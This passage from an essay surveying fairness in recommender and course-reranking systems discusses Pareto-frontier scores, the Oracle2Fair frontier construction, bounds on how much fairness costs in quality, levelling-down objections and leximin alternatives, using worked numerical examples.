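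Moving the reference point further out avoids the zeros. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) applies the same rule to solutions drawn at random, so that even poor algorithms usually score above zero. This may suit problems where all the algorithms start far from good solutions. Reranking, however, starts from lists with no quality loss, and random lists are much worse. On FaiREO's easy synthetic data, they would lose about 47% of the score. In the last row of the table, where the reference point is in that region, B leads by 42. The whole lead comes from quality losses between 8% and 50%, where B's unfairness is 1% and A's is 2%. No department would accept losses that large, since the point (5, 1) gives 1% unfairness for a loss of only 5%.

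A more defensible choice is the largest quality loss the department would accept. If that is 7%, the methods are almost equal, which matches the plot, where their curves cross several times.

### Measuring from the frontier instead

To tell how much better a method could have done, one needs to know where the frontier is. A large area or a short distance to the ideal point does not show this. In 2025, Rampisela and colleagues proposed a score based on this idea, called Distance to Pareto Frontier. Their 2026 extension adds further tests of the score's reliability.

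Their score compares recommenders by relevance and item fairness. Relevance measures how many of the items recommended to a user were ones the user chose in held-out data, and some versions also account for rank. Fairness measures how evenly the recommendations are spread over the catalogue. Higher is better for most of these measures, so the best corner of the plot is (1,1) rather than (0,0).

#### Building a frontier from test data

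The algorithm, Oracle2Fair, uses hindsight. It starts with the most relevant lists possible and makes them gradually fairer:

1. Give each user the held-out items that they chose, up to k of them. If a user chose more than k, prefer the items that other users see least. If a user chose fewer, fill the remaining places with the least recommended items.
2. Find the item that appears in the most lists and remove it from one of them. Replace it with an item that nobody sees yet or, once there are none left, with the least recommended item.
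3. Make this change for a user who chose the replacement item, if there is one. Otherwise, pick a user who has the removed item near the bottom of their list, where it adds least to relevance.
4. Move the user's relevant items to the top of the list, then record relevance and fairness.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no item appears more than km/n times, rounded up, where m is the number of users and n the number of items.

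For a music dataset with 1,836 test users, 2,823 items and lists of ten, the limit in the last step is seven appearances. If several of the recorded points have the same relevance, the algorithm keeps the fairest.

The next step is to pick a reference point on this frontier. A setting between 0 and 1 specifies what fraction of the frontier's length to travel from the most relevant end. At 0.5, the reference is the recorded point closest to halfway. Counting points instead of measuring length would pull the reference towards areas where the algorithm recorded many points close together. A recommender's score is its straight-line distance to the reference, and lower is better.

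Despite its name, the score measures a recommender's distance from the reference position, not from the nearest part of the frontier. A recommender exactly on the frontier therefore gets a poor score if it is far from that position.

#### How close the constructed frontier is to the true one

Oracle2Fair is a greedy algorithm, so it might miss better lists. In 2025, Rampisela and colleagues wrote that nobody could reasonably verify that its frontier matched the true one. In the extension, they checked this on problems small enough to solve by brute force. For each dataset, they drew 100 samples of two to five users with four or five items between them, and set k to three. Each sample has at most 100,000 possible sets of lists, which a computer can go through in about a minute. They averaged the distance from each point on the constructed frontier to the nearest point on the true one.

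This average was zero in at least 93% of the samples from every dataset, and Rampisela and colleagues describe these samples as exact matches. However, a zero means only that every constructed point lies on the true frontier. The algorithm could still have missed part of the frontier, because the average does not include distances from the true points to the constructed ones. The largest average was 0.122, on measures that run from 0 to 1.

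Nothing comparable exists for the full datasets, the largest of which has over 16,000 items. But every constructed point comes from lists that a system could show, so the true frontier is at least as good as the constructed one.

Building the full frontier took between 34 seconds and 76 minutes for five datasets, and 14 hours for the one with the most test users. Measuring relevance and fairness at only 12 evenly spaced stages gave almost the same ranking of recommenders as the full frontier and cut the 76-minute run to less than three minutes.

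#### What happened on six datasets

Rampisela and colleagues compared 16 runs on each of six public datasets covering music, beauty products, short videos, jokes and films. The runs pair each of four standard recommenders with either no reranking or one of three reranking methods. One method swaps popular items for unpopular ones where the predicted loss of relevance is smallest. The other two merge each user's original ranking with a ranking that puts rarely recommended items first.

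They scored the runs with 12 pairs of relevance and fairness measures. The run with the best relevance was never the one closest to the reference, and the fairest run was the closest about half of the time. They also checked how often simply averaging relevance and fairness would have picked a different winner:

| Dataset | Small samples with zero error | Averaging picks another best run | The same, with artificial runs |
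|---|---|---|---|
| Lastfm (music) | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| Amazon Luxury Beauty | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| QK-video | 100% | 8% | 17% |
| Jester (jokes) | 97% | 50% | 33% |
| ML-10M (films) | 100% | 33% | 92% |
| ML-20M (films) | 98% | 25% | 100% |
| All | | 29% | 74% |

On some datasets, all 16 real runs had very low relevance, so differences in fairness almost entirely determined the results, however fairness and relevance were combined. Rampisela and colleagues therefore made 11 artificial runs that cover the whole range of relevance. The first recommends only relevant items wherever possible, and each later run replaces the lists of another tenth of the users with irrelevant items. On these runs, averaging and the new score disagreed in 53 of the 72 cases.

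These figures measure disagreement, and showing that averaging is at fault takes a further argument. Rampisela and colleagues argue that an average follows whichever measure varies more. If three recommenders score 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 on relevance and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on fairness, the average ranks them by fairness. This is a real problem, but straight-line distance also depends on how widely each measure varies, as they acknowledge for cases where one measure hardly varies. The main difference is that distance squares each shortfall, so it penalises a large shortfall on one measure more than two moderate ones. Adding the shortfalls without squaring them ranks the runs exactly as the average does. Rampisela and colleagues show this algebraically for recommenders that fall below the reference on both measures, and confirm it on all six datasets.

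#### When the frontier nearly touches the ideal

On QK-video and Jester, the constructed frontier came close to both perfect relevance and perfect fairness, except when relevance was measured by precision. Precision counts every place in the list, so a list of ten cannot have perfect precision for a user who chose only two items. The other measures don't penalize the eight remaining places, so the algorithm can fill them with items that even out exposure.

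The actual recommenders were far from this frontier. On QK-video, the fairest run scored 0.979 for evenness, measured by entropy, but only 0.011 for relevance, measured by NDCG. Its distance from the reference was 0.976, almost all of it due to relevance. No other run scored above 0.04 for relevance. Reranking could hardly have closed this gap, because the recommenders had to predict which videos people would share, while Oracle2Fair used the actual shares. Distance to such a frontier therefore reflects both how hard it is to predict what people want and any quality sacrificed unnecessarily for fairness. FaiREO's quality loss excludes prediction error because it treats the recommender's scores as correct.

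### Two weaknesses of the distance score

#### Even exposure is not fairness between groups of users

Rampisela and colleagues designed the distance score for fairness to individual items and left user fairness and group fairness to future work. Fairness to items can conflict with fairness to groups of users. In the four-student example, the top-scored lists show X to both students in group A and Y to both in group B. Each course appears twice, so exposure is perfectly even, but the unfairness to each group is 100%. If everyone sees Y instead, unfairness to the groups is zero, but exposure is as uneven as it can be. A recommender may therefore have an excellent distance score while treating one group of users very badly.

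#### A dominated solution can win

The second weakness comes from measuring distance to one position on the frontier. It would remain if one replaced item fairness with O and relevance with Q. The pooled frontier of methods A and B runs from the top-scored lists through (1, 20), (2, 12) and (3, 8) to (5, 1). Its four segments have a total length of 31.5. Halfway along is 15.8, and the nearest of the five points is (1, 20), at 12.0. Taking this as the reference gives these distances:

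| Solution | Distance to (1, 20) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|
| A (1, 20) | 0 | none |
| B (2, 12) | 8.1 | none |
| B (4, 9) | 11.4 | A (3, 8) |
| Top-scored lists (0, 32) | 12.0 | none |
| A (3, 8) | 12.2 | none |
| A (6, 2) | 18.7 | B (5, 1) |
| B (5, 1) | 19.4 | none |

B's (4, 9) scores better than A's (3, 8), even though it is worse on both measures. The same happens with (6, 2) and (5, 1). The reference has 20% unfairness, so reducing unfairness below that level moves a method away from the reference and worsens its score.

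This cannot happen when a solution is worse than the reference on both measures, because improving either measure then brings the solution closer. Rampisela and colleagues assume this when they compare ways of measuring distance, and their recommenders fell so far short of the frontier that the assumption probably did no harm. The assumption would be much less safe for FaiREO, where every method starts from the top-scored lists, which are already at one end of the frontier.

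A milder case occurs in the published results. On the music data, one recommender scored 0.224 for relevance (measured by recall) and 0.707 for evenness. Another run scored slightly worse on both, at 0.220 and 0.705, and its distance was 0.661. A third run had the most even exposure of all 16, at 0.826, but its relevance was only 0.098 and its distance was 0.738. The dominated second run therefore ranked ahead of the third, which no run dominated. I would not call this an error in itself, since any single score has to rank some pairs this way. Distance to the ideal also puts A's dominated (6, 2) ahead of (1, 20) when c is 1. But a method's score alone does not show whether it is on the frontier.

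For that purpose, a simpler and more useful measure is the gap between a solution's unfairness and the lowest unfairness achieved at the same quality loss or less. B's solution at (4, 9) has a gap of one percentage point, because the pooled staircase is at 8% there. Every non-dominated solution has a gap of zero, wherever it lies on the staircase.

### A frontier bound for O and Q

The pooled staircase shows only what A and B managed to find. To learn how much room for improvement remains, one needs a limit that no lists can cross. The linear relaxation described earlier can provide it. Let L be the lowest value of V in the relaxation at some fairness weight α. No assignment can have a lower V, so every assignment satisfies:

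```
O ≥ ( L − (1 − α) × Q ) / α
```

On the plot, this is a straight line with no solutions below it. Each weight in the sweep gives another line, and the highest line at each quality loss is the lower bound on unfairness.

Suppose that the relaxation gives L = 3.6 at a weight of 0.3 for the students on whom A and B ran. Then the bound from this single line is:

| Solution | Lowest unfairness the bound allows | Largest possible improvement |
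|---|---|---|
| A (3, 8) | 5.0% | 3.0 points |
| B (4, 9) | 2.7% | 6.3 points |
| B (5, 1) | 0.3% | 0.7 points |

At a quality loss of 5%, no algorithm could get unfairness more than 0.7 points below B's. This is a much stronger claim than saying that B's solution is 5.1 points from the ideal. A bound of this kind would also settle the open question about FaiREO's hard synthetic data. If the bound there were just below 10%, it would show that nearly all of the loss comes from the students' scores rather than the searches.

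The last column is an upper limit on the improvement, and the true figure may be zero. In the four-student example, M has 50% unfairness at a quality loss of 5.6%. The relaxation reaches 16.7% at the same loss because it can split a student between two courses, but no assignment of whole students does better than M. This gap should shrink as groups grow. For 11 transfer students it may stay noticeable near zero unfairness, since making a share exact can require a fraction of a student. An integer programme removes the gap if it finishes. If it doesn't, the solver usually still reports the best lower bound it has proved so far, which can serve as L.

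All of this requires the complete table of scores, the group labels, the fair shares, k and any rules about which courses a student may see. Published averages or plotted points are not enough. The resulting bound applies only to one recommender's scores. To compare different recommenders on one plot, as Rampisela and colleagues do, researchers would need a common standard of quality, such as the courses that students went on to take. However, enrolment may already reflect which courses each student was shown, which is partly why FaiREO exists. Researchers would also have to replace Oracle2Fair's swaps, which even out how often each course appears, with swaps that even out who sees it.

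## When fairness costs little quality and when it costs much

A department needs the full table of scores and a solver to prove how much quality it must give up for a given level of fairness. It can often make a reasonable guess beforehand by estimating the smallest quality loss from any swap that improves fairness.

### What the next swap costs

Giving a student a new course means dropping the lowest-scored course in their list. The score lost is:

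```
gap(i, j) = lowest score in student i's list − score of course j for student i
```

The swap also changes the balance of the course that is dropped, which this calculation ignores.

Replacing a recommended course lowers quality only slightly when students have many near-equal alternatives. With the 60 random scores of FaiREO's easy datasets, replacing the worst course in a list with the best one outside it lowers the list's score by about 0.3%. The drop would be about 2.5% with 10 courses and about 0.03% with 600, because the average gap between adjacent scores is 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of courses.

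In practice the department needs students to see a particular course, and few students will have that course just below their cut-off. Varied tastes within a group then help to limit the quality loss. Suppose the department has to give 24 of the 40 women the programming course. If the gap is 0.10 for every woman, each swap lowers quality by 0.10. If the gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 0.20, the average gap is still 0.10, but the department can pick the 24 women with the smallest gaps, and the average loss per swap is 0.06. The first few swaps lower quality by nearly nothing and the last lowers it by 0.12, so the final steps towards perfect fairness tend to cause the largest losses.

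Differences between groups, by contrast, increase the quality lost to fairness. If women as a whole score programming lower, every score gap in the group grows, and even the swaps that reduce quality least reduce it substantially.

More groups leave less freedom to choose who sees the course. Suppose the 40 women consist of 20 new students with gaps from 0 to 0.10 and 20 transfer students with gaps from 0.10 to 0.20. If these count as separate groups, 12 of each must see the course. The new students' swaps lower quality by 0.03 on average and the transfer students' by 0.13, so the average loss per swap rises from 0.06 to 0.08. The largest group loss grows much more, from 0.036 per woman when all the women were one group to 0.078 per transfer student. In FaiREO's easy datasets, fairness likewise reduced quality more with four groups than with two, but in the hard ones the reduction was the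 same.

### "Free fairness" for items

Much of the research on this quality loss concerns fairness to items. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, ask what users lose when a platform guarantees something to every item. In their model, the platform recommends one item to each user, drawn at random with probabilities the platform chooses. A match is worth the same to the user and the item. A user's utility is measured as a fraction of what their favourite item would give them, and an item's as a fraction of what it would get if every user saw it.

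The platform maximizes the utility of the worst-off user, provided every item gets at least a fraction g of the highest utility that all items could be guaranteed at once. At g = 0, every user sees their favourite item and the worst-off user's utility is 1. The price of fairness is how far this utility falls when g = 1.

With two items, a recommender can be fair without any loss of quality. Suppose that half of the users value the first item at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, and the other half value them the other way round. Showing everyone their favourite is then best for both users and items. If all users instead value the first item at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, the strictest guarantee requires showing each item half of the time, and every user loses 44% of the value they would get from their favourite.

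The theorem covers any number of items and two types of user with exactly opposite tastes. It states that the price of fairness falls as the population approaches an even split between the types. It does not state that the price reaches zero, and it often won't. Suppose that three items are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to one type and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to the other. The closed-form solution in the proof then gives these prices:

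| Share of users in the smaller type | Price of fairness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| 1% | 42% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 50% | 21% |

The remaining 21% is due to the middle item, which is nobody's favourite but must receive 47% of the recommendations. Most of the improvement comes from a minority of 10% of users, because they account for half of the utility that the majority's least favourite item could get.

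Greenwood and colleagues tested the idea on computer science papers from arXiv. The users were authors, and the score for a new paper was the similarity between its abstract and those of the author's earlier papers. These scores had some predictive value, averaging 0.124 for papers the author later cited and 0.041 for the rest. In samples of 500 authors and 200 papers, the worst-off author lost fairly little until the guarantee reached about 90% of its maximum, and then the loss grew steeply. Authors from a single cluster of similar interests lost more than authors chosen at random. The same difference appeared in smaller tests where papers benefited from exposure alone, regardless of who saw them.

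A swap can also appear to sacrifice little quality because the recommender knows little about the user. If a system estimates a newcomer's tastes by averaging the two types above, all three items score 0.5 and no swap appears to reduce quality. The newcomer may actually value one item at 0.9 and another at 0.1. An optimizer will tend to give such users the items that nobody else wants. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, without guarantees to items, the wrong estimates need not reduce the worst-off user's utility by more than half, but with the strictest guarantees they can eliminate nearly all of it. In the arXiv test, guarantees did not increase this harm on average, because authors with unknown tastes already fared badly without them.

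### What happens with longer lists

Seputis and colleagues studied longer lists, which Greenwood and colleagues had left to future work. They guaranteed each item a minimum number of appearances and maximized the average user's utility. They used film ratings from MovieLens (943 users and 1,680 films), Amazon reviews (10,000 users and 10,000 items) and a simulated market with 1,000 users and 1,000 items. Utility stayed nearly flat as the guarantee rose when each user got one recommendation, but the strictest guarantee lowered it by 15–25% when each user got ten. Elsewhere, they report a loss of 10–30% for lists of five or ten.

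If the runs used the full tables, some of the flatness at k = 1 follows from the numbers of users and items. On MovieLens, 943 recommendations cannot cover 1,680 films, so the highest possible guarantee is zero appearances and the constraint has no effect. At k = 10, the guarantee can be as high as five. The other two datasets have as many items as users, so at k = 1 any guarantee above zero means exactly one appearance per item. Utility can therefore fall when the guarantee is introduced but not afterwards. The result for these two datasets still shows that every user could receive a different item with little loss of utility for the average user.

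Seputis and colleagues partly explain the breakdown: later places in a list go to less relevant items, so the quality lost by redistributing exposure builds up over the list. But the unconstrained lists also contain less relevant items further down, and the loss is a percentage of their total quality. The percentage therefore rises only if the later places are harder to share out than the first, which happens when users have different favourites but similar second and third choices. Seputis and colleagues also mention correlated preferences as a condition.

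Four invented users illustrate this:

| User | Item W | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.9** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | **0.9** |

Each user has a different favourite, but apart from that they all prefer W, then X. If every item must appear equally often, the total score falls as follows:

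| List length | Appearances per item | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

With one recommendation each, people's favourites already cover all four items. With two, W is in everyone's list, and two of its places have to go to Y and Z, each change lowering quality by 0.4. With four, everyone sees every item, so there is nothing to redistribute. The quality loss therefore rises with list length at first but must eventually fall. Lists of ten from a catalogue of 1,680 films are far shorter than the length at which everyone sees everything.

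*TFROM* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reranked flights, local businesses and clothing so that each provider's exposure matched the total predicted rating of its items. The quality loss was large for short lists and smaller for longer ones, and it generally stayed below 10%. The method fills the lists greedily, so a better algorithm might have lost less quality on the short ones.

The results of Seputis and colleagues do not contradict the theorem about opposite tastes, because the theorem concerns the worst-off user under randomised recommendations and their curves show the average user's utility with fixed lists.

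### The worst-served groups of users

The average user's loss can hide much larger differences between groups of users. When Seputis and colleagues maximized either average utility or the utility of the worst-off individual, disadvantaged groups received recommendations 20–40% less relevant than advantaged groups did. Minimizing conditional value at risk, which focuses on the groups with the largest losses, narrowed these differences by improving results for the worst-served groups without much harm to the others. On MovieLens, stricter guarantees to items strengthened this effect.

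These groups were based mainly on taste, such as film genres or product categories. Users with unusual tastes are an obvious group to protect with this method, but the results may not carry over to groups defined by sex or income. Seputis and colleagues tried only one grouping of users per dataset, and they acknowledge that the datasets are small.

They also assume that users pay equal attention to every position in a list. In practice, a platform could put the guaranteed items at the bottom, where they would hardly bother users but would also gain little from the guarantee. Accounting for differences in attention could therefore reduce the quality loss from guaranteeing an appearance but increase the loss from guaranteeing exposure.

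### When fairness improves relevance

In the Amazon study of search rankings, Mahapatra and colleagues found that a moderate amount of fairness made rankings more relevant. Fairness here meant similar average exposure for two groups of items, such as cheaper and more expensive products. The table gives relevance as NDCG, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

| Data | Trained for relevance alone | Best result with fairness | Gain |
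|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 0.5981 | 0.6105 | 2.1% |
| Web pages | 0.6392 | 0.6973 | 9.1% |
| Products | 0.9204 | 0.9381 | 1.9% |

If a model already has the highest attainable relevance, adding a second goal cannot raise it. The models trained for relevance alone were therefore not on the frontier.

This can happen in two ways. Training may fail to find the most relevant model even for the training data. This seems to have happened with the web pages, where training for relevance alone did not improve relevance. Even an ordinary weighted sum of relevance and fairness reached 0.6948 there, almost as high as the best method. Alternatively, the model may fit accidental patterns in the training data that do not recur in new searches. A fairness term can reduce this by restricting which models are acceptable, which is called regularization.

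Mahapatra and colleagues attribute the gains partly to regularization. The highest score on each dataset came from a "querywise" method, which balances relevance and fairness separately for each search. This restricts the model more than balancing the averages does, because an imbalance in one search cannot offset the opposite imbalance in another. Under strict limits on unfairness, the same restriction made the querywise methods' rankings less relevant than those of the other methods.

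Luck may account for part of the gains of about 2%, because each is the best result from many fairness weights and several methods, compared with a single model trained for relevance alone.

FaiREO could not record a gain of this kind, because its quality loss cannot be negative.

Seputis and colleagues found a different gain when they simulated a market in which each item can be sold once. Moderate fairness guarantees often increased the share of items sold, because the most relevant lists did not account for stock and gave more recommendations to items that quickly sold out. Moderate guarantees also raised the total value of sales, but that result is much less surprising because the simulation assigned higher values to less popular items.

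### Fairness to users and fairness to items

Zhang, Fang and Sun (2027) also estimated how much recommendation quality falls when a model treats users more fairly. In *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, they trained a recommender on MovieLens with two fairness weights. One sets the penalty for unequal performance among users who contribute similar amounts of useful training data. The other sets the penalty for giving a group worse recommendations than another group that contributes less.

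They tried ten values of each weight, or 100 combinations. NDCG was highest, at 0.3444, when the first weight was 0.01 and the second was zero. Large weights lowered it by about 5–10%. In their main comparison, the same model without fairness terms averaged 0.3355 over five runs, with a spread of 0.0233, or about 7%. The measured loss is therefore similar to the variation between runs. Measuring from the best of 100 results probably also exaggerates the loss.

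The quality loss also depends on the kind of fairness. Zhang and colleagues consider it fair for users who contribute less data to get worse recommendations, though they say that service should not fall below a reasonable minimum. Their figure does not show how much quality would be lost by helping the worst-served users.

Costs of fairness to items are an even less reliable guide, because the same tastes can make one kind of fairness free and the other expensive. Take the two items worth 0.9 and 0.1 again, and suppose that the users form two groups of equal size. The lowest possible loss, for the worst-off user or the most degraded group, is:

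| Tastes | Equal exposure for both items | Equal shares of each item for both groups |
|---|---|---|
| The groups prefer different items | 0 | 44% |
| Everyone prefers the same item | 44% | 0 |

When the groups prefer different items, as in the four-student example, the top-scored lists show each item to only one group. Evening out the groups' shares then means showing half of each group the item they like less. When everyone prefers the same item, the top-scored lists already treat the groups identically. A department whose men and women prefer different courses might therefore lose little recommendation quality by giving every course an audience, but lose a lot by balancing the men and women in each audience.

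The published costs also differ in whose loss they measure:

| Study | Fairness to | Whose quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyzou and colleagues | Groups of students | Most degraded group | 0.1–10% for zero unfairness on synthetic data |
| Zhang and colleagues | Users, according to their contribution | Average user | About 5–10% with large weights |
| Greenwood and colleagues | Individual items | Worst-off user | Fairly low up to about 90% of the strictest guarantee, then steep |
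| Seputis and colleagues | Individual items | Average user | Near zero for one recommendation, 15–25% for ten |
| Wu and colleagues, *TFROM* | Providers of items | All users together | Below 10% in most cases |
| Mahapatra and colleagues | Two groups of items | Average search | A gain of 2–9% at best |

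## What two numbers for a whole population leave out

Polyzou and colleagues summarize a whole department with two numbers, the unfairness to its most affected group and the quality loss for the group that loses the most. A plan can do well on both and still make some students worse off for no good reason. Both numbers also depend on scores, targets and groups that people can dispute.

### Equality that helps nobody

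Many ranking methods maximize total utility, meaning the benefit people get, minus a penalty for inequality. Do and colleagues argue that this can waste utility:

1. Lowering the utility of better-off people reduces inequality, even if nobody else gains.
2. If the penalty is heavy enough, the reduction in inequality outweighs the lost utility.
3. The method may therefore reject a plan that would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

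The wasteful plan still looks optimal on a plot of total utility against inequality, because the better plan is less equal. Suppose that a recommender for four users has three possible plans:

| Plan | Utility of each user | Running total, from the worst-off up | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 6, 12, 20 | 2.2 |
| Narrowed | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 3, 8, 13, 20 | 1.4 |
| Levelled | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 |

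If the penalty is more than about 8.5 times the standard deviation, the method picks Levelled, although every user would be better off under Narrowed.

Plotting the running totals gives a generalised Lorenz curve. One plan Lorenz-dominates another if its curve is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. Narrowed dominates both of the other plans, even though its best-off user has less than under Unequal, because a transfer from a better-off user to a worse-off one is an improvement under Lorenz dominance. A plan that gave every user 4 would have running totals of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Its curve would start above Narrowed's and end below it, so neither plan would dominate the other, and someone would have to choose between them.

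Do and colleagues count rankings as fair if they are Lorenz-efficient, meaning that no alternative dominates them in this way. They find such rankings with the welfare function described earlier, which adds up these values:

```
value of utility x  =   x^s      if s is between 0 and 1
                        log x    if s = 0
                        −x^s     if s is negative
```

With the logarithm, raising someone from 2 to 3 counts about three times as much as raising someone from 7 to 8. Among the four plans, Narrowed is best at s = 0, and the plan that gives everyone 4 becomes best somewhere between s = −3 and s = −4. Neither Unequal nor Levelled is best at any value of s below 1.

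The researchers tested this on the listening histories of about 1,900 Last.fm users. When they required fairly even exposure for items (a Gini index of 0.5 or less), their method gave users more total utility than three rival methods at the same level of inequality. They also simulated a service that matches 13,000 Twitter users with one another. Lowering s from 1 to −5 raised the combined utility of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but total utility fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. Both results are Lorenz-efficient or very close to it, so someone must still decide how much total utility to give up for the worst-off users. The rival method that penalized unequal utility eventually stopped helping the worst-off users and only made the others worse off.

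### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem, known as the levelling-down objection:

1. If equality is good in itself, then taking a benefit away from better-off people is an improvement in at least one respect, even if nobody gains.
2. A change that harms some people and helps nobody is not an improvement in any respect.
3. Equality is therefore not good in itself.

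A city could make access to public housing equal by abolishing it. Most egalitarians reply that they value welfare as well as equality, so they can call the abolition worse overall. This concedes that it is better in one respect, but people who reject the second premise see no problem with that. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that anyone who levels down must justify it to the people harmed, and that machine-learning researchers rarely do. Their argument does not depend on whether the objection succeeds.

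Mittelstadt and colleagues' main example is a cancer-screening model that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. To narrow the gap, its designers can flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain. At some point, further flags would cause too many false alarms, and the only way to close the remaining gap is to miss more cancers in white patients. An optimizer will often miss some of those cancers from the start, because changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. They also ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, with slightly larger models. Under each of three fairness measures, the gap narrowed partly because the better-served group did worse. They acknowledge that this result alone doesn't prove the harm was avoidable.

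Some measures reward levelling down more directly. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that the Pareto frontier for yes-or-no decisions can include rules that favour people who are less likely to succeed. For instance, if fairness requires borrowers from two groups to repay equally often, a lender can comply by accepting weaker applicants from the stronger group.

The law can have the same gap. A ban on treating one group less favourably than another permits treating both badly, although Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that equality law also aims to improve the position of disadvantaged groups. Under a legal settlement, Meta uses a system called VRS to even out which groups see ads for opportunities such as housing. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested it with real ads. VRS reduced the differences that the settlement measures,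 but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads. The settlement did not require Meta to keep reaching as many people.

#### Does the quality-loss axis prevent it?

FaiREO's second axis, quality loss, helps because it is large when everyone's lists are made bad. But it measures lost score, and someone may lose an opportunity with little change in score. In the department where 60 men see programming and 40 women see statistics, suppose programming scores 0.77 for men and 0.74 for women, while statistics scores 0.75 for men and 0.78 for women. The scores of the other four courses total 3.33 for everyone.

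| Plan | Men who see programming | Women who see programming | Unfairness | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-scored lists | 60 | 0 | 24% | 0 |
| Programming for everyone | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.97% |
| Statistics for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49% |
| Fair plan with the lowest loss | 21 | 14 | 0 | 0.34% |
| Programming for 40% of women, men unchanged | 60 | 16 | 14.4% | 0.39% |

The fair plan with the lowest loss removes programming from 39 men's lists and adds it to 14 women's. It dominates the last plan, in which more women see programming and no man loses it. If programming leads to good jobs and statistics doesn't, the department may reasonably prefer the last plan. Every list has five places, so a student who loses one course gains another. Whether this is levelling down depends on what the courses are worth, but FaiREO's unfairness measure treats all courses alike.

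If scores are the only measure, any reranking that changes the total score is levelling down, because no student can do better than their top-scored list. Defenders of FaiREO must argue either that the scores are wrong about some students or that seeing a course has value that the scores don't capture. As a remedy, Tanji and colleagues search for the fairest model among those where no group can do better without another doing worse. Applied to FaiREO's quality losses, their rule would permit only the top-scored lists and any lists that tie with them.

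Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group and improving the results of groups that fall below it. The software toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) supports this. In one example, it requires a skin-condition classifier to detect at least 70% of positive cases in each group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that combining equality with a baseline for each group rules out levelling down. A department could require that at least 40% of each group see programming and that no group see it less often than before. Both rules are linear constraints, so they fit into the integer programme described earlier.

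### What the largest loss hides

FaiREO's quality axis also conceals a simpler kind of waste:

1. Quality loss on the plot is the largest loss of any group.
2. Losses of 5.6% for group A and 8.3% for group B therefore give the same value as losses of 8.3% for both.
3. If unfairness is also equal, the two plans share a point, although one is better for group A and no worse for group B.

With more groups, the plans behind one point can differ much more. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) raises this problem with models that minimize only the largest group error. It proposes minimizing the second-largest error among those models, then the third-largest, and so on, a rule usually called leximin. For quality losses, the rule sorts each plan's losses from largest to smallest and prefers the plan with the smaller loss at the first position where they differ. Here, the largest losses tie at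 8.3%, so the plan with a second-largest loss of 5.6% beats the one with a second-largest loss of 8.3%.

*Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (2019) suggests a method that can easily be adapted to find a leximin plan at a given level of unfairness. The solver finds the best result it can guarantee every group, fixes the result for the group that prevents a better guarantee, and repeats for the remaining groups. Because students can't be divided into fractions, there may be several groups that could be the worst-off, and fixing the wrong one can miss the best plan. A safer method is to minimize the largest loss, then the sum of the two largest without raising the largest, then the sum of the three largest, and so on.

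Leximin does more than remove waste. These three plans for four groups have the same largest loss:

| Plan | Group losses (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 |
| Leximin | 8, 6, 6, 6 | 26 |
| Lowest total | 8, 7, 1, 1 | 17 |

Under leximin, two groups each lose five extra points to save another group one point. Breaking ties by the lowest total loss would also rule out Uniform, without giving such strict priority to the worse-off. The case for leximin depends on whether that priority is right and on which quantity is compared. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) notes that the rule can be applied to relative improvements or to utilities themselves, and the worst-off group may differ between the two.

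A chart with one bar per group avoids having to choose a summary. Polyzou and colleagues draw such charts for three datasets, with unfairness above the axis and quality loss below it. In the chart for the hard data with four groups, the full search had lower group losses than the other methods but left more unfairness. The other methods had removed unfairness in every group once the fairness weight reached 0.5.

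Even these charts can hide individual losses. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that does well on average, so a rule that helps the worst-off group would not help them. In assignment F of the four-student example, group B's loss of 8.3% falls entirely on B1, who loses 16.7%. Reporting the largest individual loss in each group would show this.

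### Disputed scores, targets and groups

Unfairness and quality loss are both calculated from inputs taken as given. FaiREO measures quality loss relative to the top-scored lists, so it leaves out any harm that biased scores cause before reranking.

Suppose the correct score of programming for the department's women is 0.90, but the recommender gives it 0.74 because few women have rated it. The women's best possible lists would total 4.23, while their top-scored lists total 4.11, so they lose 2.8% when the plot shows zero loss. Recommending programming to everyone would help all of the women and harm none of the men, yet this plan has the largest measured loss of the three fair plans in the earlier table.

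When a group has few ratings, a harmful swap in its lists can also look harmless, as with the newcomers in Greenwood and colleagues' model. An optimizer may therefore make more of its changes in that group's lists.

No calculation based on the same scores can detect these errors. The department needs outside evidence, such as ratings from women who took programming after an adviser suggested it. It can at least check how large an error would change its decision. If programming scored just over 0.02 higher for women, programming for everyone would have a lower loss than statistics for everyone. If it scored 0.04 higher, that plan would have no loss. With margins this small, the department should not rely on the original ranking of the plans.

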